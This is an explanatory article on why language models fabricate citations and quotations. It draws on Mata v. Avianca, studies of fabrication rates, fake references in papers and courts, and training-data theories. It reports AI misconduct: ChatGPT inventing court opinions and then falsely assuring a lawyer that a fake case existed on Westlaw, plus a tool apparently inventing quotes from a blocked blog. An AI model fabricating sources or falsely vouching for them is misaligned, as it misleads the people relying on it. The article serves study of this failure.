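# Why Language Models Fabricate Verbatim Quotations and Citations

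## What fabricated quotations and citations are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce references to papers, books and court cases that do not exist, and quotations that nobody said or wrote. Researchers usually call both "hallucination", a loose term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a federal court filing that relied on fake judicial opinions generated by ChatGPT.

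Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability with a two-year time limit, and Mata's side needed precedents in which a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had only limited access to federal cases and turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed the exchange from the chat history in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked for an argument, and ChatGPT produced one without citing any case. He then typed "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied some each time.

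The filing of March 1, 2023 cited and quoted these cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. Six of the opinions (*Varghese*, *Shaboon*, *Petersen*, *Martinez*, *Durden* and *Miller*) were entirely invented. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, in large part because they stood by the opinions after others had questioned them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion.

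*Varghese* has a citation in the proper form, 925 F.3d 1339, which gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page. It also has a docket number and a panel of three real judges, although one of them sits on a different appeals court. The docket number and the page belong to other cases. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion opens with a claim for the wrongful death of one Varghese, then discusses another Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking.

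### Kinds of failure

The invented opinion cites other cases, which together show most of the ways a citation or quotation can be wrong. The court examples in the table below come from that opinion. The examples with politicians come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled after 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news.

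| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A reference to a paper, book or court case that does not exist | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153. The case at that page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. |
| Corrupted citation | A reference to a real work with one or more wrong fields | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a Supreme Court decision of 1996, appears as an appeals court decision of 2008. |
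| Misgrounded citation | A real source that does not support the claim it accompanies | *In re Rimstat* appears as authority on bankruptcy stays. It concerns sanctions for a lawyer's misconduct. |
| Fabricated quotation | Words in quotation marks that the named source never said or wrote | A passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, supposedly from *El Al v. Tseng*, which contains no such passage. |
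| Misquotation | A quotation close to a real passage but with altered wording | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." |
| Real quotation, wrong speaker | Genuine words credited to someone else | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with "balanced and fair", a phrase of his minister Yulia Svyrydenko. |

Some cases fit more than one row. The *Zicherman* reference has a real name and the right volume number, 516, but the wrong series, page, court and year. The real decision also has nothing to do with bankruptcy stays, so the citation is misgrounded as well as corrupted. Another case in the same opinion, *In re BDC 56*, has the right volume number, 330, but nearly everything after it is wrong. This looks more like partial recall than pure invention, though two matching numbers are weak evidence.

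Researchers also draw the line between fabricated and corrupted citations in different places, so two studies could report quite different fabrication rates for identical output. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, constantly found references with a real paper's title, the correct first author and several invented coauthors. They reserve "fabricated" for references whose title matches no indexed paper, so they would count such a reference as "verifiable", with an error in the author field, if its identifier led to the right paper. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, would label the same reference fake because they require the title, authors, identifier, venue and year all to match the record, within some tolerance. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature,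 does not count a reference as a hallucination merely because it omits an author, if the rest is correct and a reader can identify the work.

The term "misgrounded" comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial legal research tools. Its example is a correct answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case. The paper describes such errors as potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A search will often expose an invented case, but to catch a misgrounded citation, someone has to read and understand the source and compare it with the claim.

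In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort misgrounding into nine types, ranging from a changed number or a reversed finding to a claim for which the source offers no evidence. People make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals, published years before ChatGPT's release, that put the total rate of such errors at 25.4%. Of the failures in the table, misgrounding seems closest to an ordinary mistake about what a document contains.

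In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with invented quotations attributed to the engineer Scott Shambaugh. It took the article down two days later and, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, dismissed the reporter. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI tools, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports his guess that the tool could not read the page and made something up. His guess fits how these systems work, since a model that has no access to a text can still write sentences in quotation marks and attribute them to someone.

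### How a language model produces a reference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

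A language model generates the string "925 F.3d 1339" the way it generates any other phrase, by predicting what comes next, without looking anything up. After "925" in a legal brief, the name of a law report is very likely. After "F.3d", a number is almost certain, and the model has to assign probabilities to specific numbers whether or not it learned the right one in training.

Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that it assigns a high probability to real text. Parametric memory is what the model can then produce from its weights alone, without consulting a document. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so if it is given half a bibliography, it will usually write more entries. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences or rewards. Fabrication could originate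 in either stage, and the remedy would depend on which.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer updates. These lists are the model's internal activity. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions represent recognisable concepts, such as a particular city or legal language. Researchers call these directions features. To find out what information the activity contains, they also train probes, which are simple classifiers that take the numbers from one layer and predict a label, such as whether the reference the model is writing is real or fabricated. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains that information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires a different experiment.

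The usual measure of a probe, or of any other warning signal, is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated reference gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. If three real references get scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two fabricated ones get 0.5 and 0.9, the fabricated reference scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

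Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred references 80% confidence, about eighty should be real. A model can be calibrated without being able to tell real references from fabricated ones. For example, if 40% of a model's references are real and it reports 40% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 and doesn't help anyone choose which references to trust.

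A model can also abstain, or decline to give an answer or a source instead of guessing. Its error rate then depends on whether abstentions are counted in the total. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 abstained about half the time. It fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, but in 21.3% of those that supplied one.

### Three possible differences from ordinary factual errors

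In 2025 Microsoft's assistant Copilot gave the number of NATO members as 30 when it was 32, according to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. That is an ordinary factual error, and an invented court case is not obviously a different kind of error. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts fabricated citations and invented quotes in their own category, "attribution and provenance", separate from false claims about the world. But the errors in that category may still have the same cause as a model's other errors. Fabricated quotations and citations might differ from other errors in three ways, all of which are proposals at this point.

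Anyone who cites a work asserts that it exists. When Copilot gave the wrong number of NATO members, there was a correct number it could have given. *Varghese* is an invented case, so it has no correct docket number, and the only right response to a question about its holding is that the case does not exist. If this difference matters to the mechanism, a model needs something like a judgement of whether a name is familiar, separate from its knowledge of facts about the thing named, and fabrications should appear where that judgement fails. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) uses invented references as a "model organism" for studying hallucination, and one reason is that existence is comparatively easy to check. Existence claims do not fully set citations apart, though, because other fabrications make them too. ChatGPT, for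 example, invented an official EU policy called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The more important distinction may be between inventing things and getting facts wrong about real ones, with citations the most visible case of the first.

The need for exactness may also set these failures apart. The claim that Trudeau had called the trade war stupid would have passed as a paraphrase, and several news outlets had reported him in roughly those terms, but the quotation marks made it false. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* states that a direct quotation "implies a much higher expectation of exactitude than simple paraphrasing". The numbers in a citation must be just as exact, since a wrong page number leads to a different case. If exactness is what sets these failures apart, models should recall what a text is about far more reliably than how it is worded. They should also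 have trouble with other strings that must be exact, such as telephone numbers, in which case the problem would not be specific to sources.

Legal and scientific writing contains enormous numbers of citations in a handful of patterns, while any one case or paper may appear only a few times. A model therefore has far more opportunity to learn the format of citations than the contents of a particular one. If this explanation is right, the contents of a model's references should become less accurate as works become more obscure, while the formatting stays as good. Realistic formatting can also hide a fabrication. Schwartz told the court that the captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts had made the opinions seem authentic. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a fabricated citation as looking "exactly as supported as a real one" to an evaluator who does not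 check. Fluent prose hides ordinary errors too, so this may be a difference of degree, but readers tend to take a volume and page number as a sign that someone has looked something up, which they would not assume of a plain sentence.

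## How often models invent sources, and what the inventions look like

### How researchers check a reference

To check a reference, researchers look up its title in an index such as PubMed, which covers medicine, or OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research in all fields. Genuine references often have typos or leave out a subtitle, so a near match usually counts. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes for titles at least 90% similar to the one a model gave, then reviewed every candidate by hand. Indexes lack many recent papers, so some researchers follow up with a web search. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) started with OpenAlex, then had a language model search the web for every reference that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

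The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on how closely a reference must match a real work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each reference out of 100 (60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year) and counted anything under 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini hallucinated 45.3% of its references, but with a cut-off of 65 the rate was 16.7%. Naser also had a model with web access look for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of them were real works. The lower rate is therefore probably closer to the share of fabricated citations, since most of the difference consists of real works, many of them presumably cited with errors.

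How far a flag can be trusted also depends on how many of the references being checked are false. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the same software to check references written by models and references in published papers. The software searches DBLP, a computer science index, then Google Scholar, then the web. In a sample of 400 model-written references that it had flagged, 392 were false. It also flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from published papers, but only 739 of those flagged (29%) were invalid, and more than half were real works that people found by searching harder. The software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand published references, but nearly all published references are real, so its mistakes still outnumbered its correct flags. About half of the model-written references were false, so most of its flags there were correct.

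Google Scholar also contains entries for fabricated works. It lists works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated citation can get its own entry once someone publishes it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that such entries for nonexistent publications have increased steeply since 2024.

In law, the main difficulty in checking citations is incomplete databases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a check of statute citations against a sparse database built from court decisions. All 54 citations it flagged named real statute articles. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI systems as checkers with access to CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash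 flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere first, flagged 25.0%.

### Rates for models answering from memory

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to Naser, 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references were fabricated.

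In the broadest recent test, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Each answer was either one reference or a refusal. Across all models, 55.4% of answers were fabricated. Rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the time, to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Among models that rarely declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 13.0%.

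The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got every field right in 31.8%. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its answers. Fifty of the 69 passages had appeared in print with a fabricated reference, so the set may lean towards claims that are hard to source. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the fabrication rates may be too high for the best models now.

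In other studies, researchers ask models for lists of papers and report the share of references that are fabricated. Xu and colleagues had 13 models name 10, 20 or 30 papers at a time in each of 40 fields of computer science. The share fabricated ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 50.9% for GPT-5. Half of the test conditions had an online search setting switched on, but it made no consistent difference, possibly because it did not give the models their full search tools. Naser tested ten models in four disciplines and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, or from 9.3% to 23.8% with the looser cut-off.

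All three tests included DeepSeek-V3.1. It fabricated 14.2% of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues, and 28.9% or 14.0% in Naser's, depending on the cut-off. For the biomedical passages, it gave a verifiable reference only 45.4% of the time, although some of the rest were real titles with a wrong identifier. The task probably explains much of the difference. A model asked for ten papers on computer vision can name the ten most famous, but a model asked for the source of a particular sentence has to identify that source. Even within the test by Xu and colleagues, the same model's rate went from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the miscellaneous computer science category.

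The number of references a model has to produce may also matter. GPT-5-mini had the lowest fabrication rate in Naser's test, 11.4%, while the larger GPT-5 fabricated half of its references in Xu and colleagues' test. GPT-5-mini also gave only about half as many references as most of the other models in Naser's test, whereas Xu and colleagues required a fixed number. A model that can stop when it can't recall any more real papers should fabricate less, but the two tests differ in too many ways to confirm this.

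Newer models do not always invent fewer sources. The fabrication rate Naser measured fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Model size is a more reliable guide. In the biomedical study, wherever a developer had models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references.

### The anatomy of a false reference

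Chen and colleagues checked each field of a reference separately. They asked nine models, all with downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. They repeated this in eight citation styles, which produced about 108,000 references. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of references with each field correct when the model was asked for 15. A DOI is the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for a paper.

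| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Author lists were correct least often for every model. This may be partly because a list has several names, and one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. If a model got each name right 80% of the time, independently, it would get all five names in a list right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

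Some parts of a citation are wrong more often than others. In the biomedical study, Topaz and colleagues found that among references that led to a real paper, the journal was correct in 97.1%, the year in 95.8% and the author list in only 51.7%. Even the faulty lists usually had the right first author, so the model often seems to have learned the first author's name and to fill in the others. One possible reason is that texts citing a paper tend to shorten its author list to the first author and "et al."

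Finding a real paper and describing it correctly also seem to be partly separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%. But among those references, Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got the DOI right more often than the title, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it has memorized an unusual number of identifiers. It is hard to see why a model would memorize a paper's identifier but not its title. The checking method could partly explain this, because it starts from the DOI whenever there is one and might count a DOI that belongs to another paper as correct. Such mismatches do occur. One model in the biomedical study gave the exact title of a paper on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

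For any given field, error rates across the eight citation styles were within four percentage points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This fits the idea that models learn the format of citations separately from the contents of particular ones. Topic mattered far more than style. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got nearly all titles wrong on some topics and more than 90% right on others.

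Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list, dropped at the third and then stayed roughly level. Chen and colleagues conclude that models produce their most reliably memorized references first. Presumably these are the best-known works. The early drop may explain why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent difference between lists of 10 and lists of 30, since most of the entries in both come after the first two.

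Wholly invented references look generic, but the names in them are often those of real, widely published researchers. Xu and colleagues found an invented reference in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reference credits "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson, in a *Journal of Software Engineering*. In papers on the preprint server arXiv, Zhao and colleagues estimate that authors named in hallucinated references are 22.2% less likely than those in genuine ones to match a real researcher's profile. Those who do match have published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable genuine references.

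Invented references also tend to have recent dates. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were false, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure was almost unavoidable, because the models came out that year or earlier and their training data can have included few papers from 2025.

The format of hallucinated references also gives weaker signs. Naser trained a classifier on surface features alone, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. It separated hallucinated from verified references with an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for models it had not seen in training. Hallucinated references had slightly fewer authors, and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of verified ones. A reader would hardly notice these differences in a single reference.

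Naser argues that false references are mostly distorted memories of real works rather than inventions, because only 6.0% of the hallucinated references bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. About 58% scored between 65 and 79, and most of these probably derive from real works. The case is much weaker for the 31% that scored between 50 and 64. A reference with a matching author and year already has 40 points, so it reaches 50 if its title has a similarity of one-sixth to a real one. An invented title made of the field's usual vocabulary could reach that similarity by chance.

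In the biomedical study, by contrast, fabricated citations were about twice as common as corrupted ones when a model had to source a particular claim. Of all answers, 55.4% had a title that matched no indexed paper, and about another 28% named a real paper but got at least one field or the identifier wrong. When a passage had been published with a fabricated reference, the models generally invented a different one, which suggests they were not repeating fakes from their training data.

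### False case citations

An American case citation normally gives the parties' names, the volume, law report and page, the court, and the year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", from the federal appeals court in New York in 1993. Each part has the right form, but the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Law reports print one case after another, so almost any plausible volume and page number will lead to some real case. A checker therefore has to compare the names as well.

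Citations to Westlaw, which gives each decision its own number, fail in the same way. A lawyer in a federal case in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, supposedly a state court decision of March 27, 2019. The Westlaw number in the citation belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York dated one day later. The nearly matching date may be a coincidence, or a model may have learned roughly which numbers go with which dates. Other invented citations include less to check. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case only as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", with no report or page.

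In the standard early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the study's hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. These rates also count wrong answers about real cases, so they don't measure how often models fabricate citations. In one task, for example, the model received a real citation and had to state what the court had decided.

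Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had eight successive default ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked over 8,000 case citations in the results. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the cited place in the law report. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The GPT-4o model had the lowest rate even though it cited the least-known cases, so obscure cases do not seem to explain the later rise. Newer models put more citations into each document, so a document can contain more hallucinated ones even when the rate per citation is lower.

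Models do far worse when they have to find particular cases. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models descriptions of the legal questions in 1,000 real court opinions and asked for the citations each court had relied on. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, counting both missing and extra citations against the model. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80. Because real, relevant cases that the court did not cite also lowered the score, it does not show what share of the citations were fabricated. But the models rarely admitted that they did not know. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation.

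Models seem to invent statutes less often than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators marked 66.9% of mentions of precedents as hallucinated, against 14.8% of mentions of laws. The best current models may have almost stopped inventing statutes. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the best models almost never cited a law or section that does not exist. All 33 models together made 19,815 such citations. In 16,209 of them, the law itself did not exist, and two small Nemotron models from Nvidia produced most of these.

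Some of the gap between statutes and cases may come from how researchers count. Statute sections are usually numbered in order, so a check for whether the cited section exists will often miss a wrong number. A case citation has to pair the right names with the right page, which a guess will almost never do.

### Spread into published papers and courts

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. To estimate how many were fake without judging each one, they measured the share that matched no known work and subtracted the pre-ChatGPT share, which reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the indexes. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN (working papers in the social sciences and law). If the trend held until December,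 the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The excess of unmatched references was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with such signs. This suggests that AI raised the share of unmatched references, though other causes are possible. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, since it misses fake references that Google Scholar already lists because several papers cited them.

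These rates are far below those from tests of models, as expected, because most references in papers do not come straight from a model's memory and authors catch some of the errors. The growth came mainly from papers with only a few unmatched references, though in an earlier audit Topaz and colleagues found an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints with such references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there.

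The share of papers with a false reference is higher than the share of references that are false, because a paper has dozens of references and only one has to be false for the paper to count. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid citation in 604 of 56,381 papers (1.07%) from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. It was already near 0.9% before ChatGPT, so language models can't have caused all of the invalid citations. A paper from 2022 cites a conference talk that never took place. Another 16 papers give the wrong title for a well-known paper called AugMix, apparently because the "cite" button on a reviewing website supplied it.

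*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found a sharper increase at four conferences on high-performance computing. In 2021, no papers cited untraceable or reworded titles. In 2025, 13 of 353 papers cited a total of 38, and most of the listed authors were wrong in 46 references. None of the papers disclosed that AI had produced citations, although all four conferences required authors to acknowledge its use.

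The usual source for court cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 cases by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper from October 2026, gives the latest exact count of 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. About two-thirds are from the United States, according to figures collected that month by Vaquill, a legal software company. Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

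The database counts court matters, not citations, and a single matter can involve many fake cases. It includes only the fakes that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. The count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many filings were written with AI. Part of the database's growth comes from better collection. The October count implies 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database had listed at the end of 2025.

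## How training data decides which references a model can recall

Language models learn references from their training text, so gaps in that text could lead them to invent references. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such gaps force a model to state falsehoods under certain conditions, but they argued that most references don't meet those conditions.

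### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example in the paper is what a woman named Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and get new sums right, but references are arbitrary because no rule determines which plausible titles belong to real papers.

Suppose a training corpus has 1,000 documents with one fact each, and 200 of these facts appear in only one document. A document picked at random then has a one-in-five chance of containing a fact that is missing from the other 999. The next document from the same source therefore has about the same chance of containing a fact that is nowhere in the corpus. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass and have long estimated it from the share of items seen exactly once (the Good-Turing estimate).

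Kalai and Vempala then consider a calibrated model, meaning here that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text equally often, on average. About a fifth of the model's statements must be unseen, because that is the proportion in real text. But the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones, such as statements about lunches Wilkins didn't have, vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly a fifth of its output will therefore be false, even if every document in the corpus is accurate.

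The full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents. With a billion documents, 7/√n is only about 0.0002, and the term before it is also tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The remaining way for a model to avoid hallucinating is to be miscalibrated. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, because new facts keep appearing in real text. Post-training seems to have a milder version of this effect, since it made GPT-4 hallucinate less but also made it less calibrated.

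The proof assumes that there is no prompt and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that they are equally common on average. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, points out that without this last assumption, the error term grows with the corpus, so the bound rules nothing out once the corpus is large enough.

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, and it is low for references because they usually appear many times. Authors want people to find their work, and even a paper that nobody cites tends to be on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the missing mass for references is small and that there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent any. They make an exception for very recent papers, which have had little time to accumulate mentions. Their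 argument is about articles and books. It may be weaker for court cases, since a minor opinion that no later court cited could easily appear in only one place.

If this is right, a model's errors about a stranger's lunch are easier to excuse than its invented papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it learned.

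Appearing more than once is evidently not enough for reliable recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala later wrote with two colleagues, reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right, although the dissertation presumably appears in several places online.

### How accuracy rises with citations

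Outsiders can't count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training data, so Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used citation counts as a substitute. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi then checked all 100 records by hand on Google Scholar. Only 15 were entirely correct, while 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

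For the real papers, Niimi measured how closely each record resembled the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75 across 81 records). On the fitted line, the expected similarity is about 0.53 at 100 citations, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.94 at 10,000.

Niimi also identifies two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the data. The second, at around 1,200, is where near-verbatim recall begins. It is the citation count of the least-cited paper that the model reproduced almost perfectly, and the model still got many papers above it wrong. The paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation has 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, venue and pages for it. The true page range starts at 9459 and the model's at 945, which could be partial recall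 or coincidence. For a paper on Switch Transformers with 3,143 citations, the model listed the last of the three authors first and added four people who did not write it.

Some parts of a record become reliable at much lower citation counts than others. Among the 68 partly wrong records, the accuracy of titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low counts, while coauthors and venues were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text but seldom give the other details outside reference lists.

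The model learns coauthors late, which would also explain why complete author lists are the field most often wrong in larger tests. The result for venues is harder to reconcile with those tests. Topaz and colleagues found that nearly all journals were right in references that led to a real paper, but they counted only references with a working identifier, and the model presumably remembered those references well.

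Niimi found no relation between a paper's citation count and whether the model got the year right, and concluded that the model guesses the year from the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for recent papers and gave 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty records in Niimi's error analysis have the year 2023.

The study covers one model, one field and a small sample. An invented paper has no citation record of its own, so the correlation shows how accurately the model describes real papers, not how often it makes papers up. Niimi notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invented references in a later test with 1,000 records, reported in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), but the thresholds for those models could be quite different.

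Well-known papers have an advantage in other fields too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models the title and first author of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for the full reference. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, even though the models could search the web. Memory can't explain all of this gap, because GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ends before both. The newest papers were probably harder to find by searching.

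### How real records blend into an invented one

An earlier paper by Niimi, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), traces an invented reference to its likely origins. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a paper that does not exist, but most parts of the citation resemble something real.

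| Field | Invented reference | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who published a marketing paper with Vijay Mahajan in 2007 |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis", a 2005 paper by three other authors |
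| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal of that name |
| Year, volume and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | No known source |

The two titles are identical up to the word "Using". If the model had memorized the 2005 paper, it would have given "iso-value" a very high probability at that point. If it had memorized the paper only weakly, it would favor words that are common in marketing, such as "customer data". Each later word then depends on the wrong ones before it. This is a reconstruction from the output, since Niimi could not look inside GPT-4.1.

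Even the volume number, 12 for 2010, is plausible, because the journal published volume 9 in 2008 and volume 14 in 2013. The paper doesn't exist, but the model may have learned roughly which volumes go with which years.

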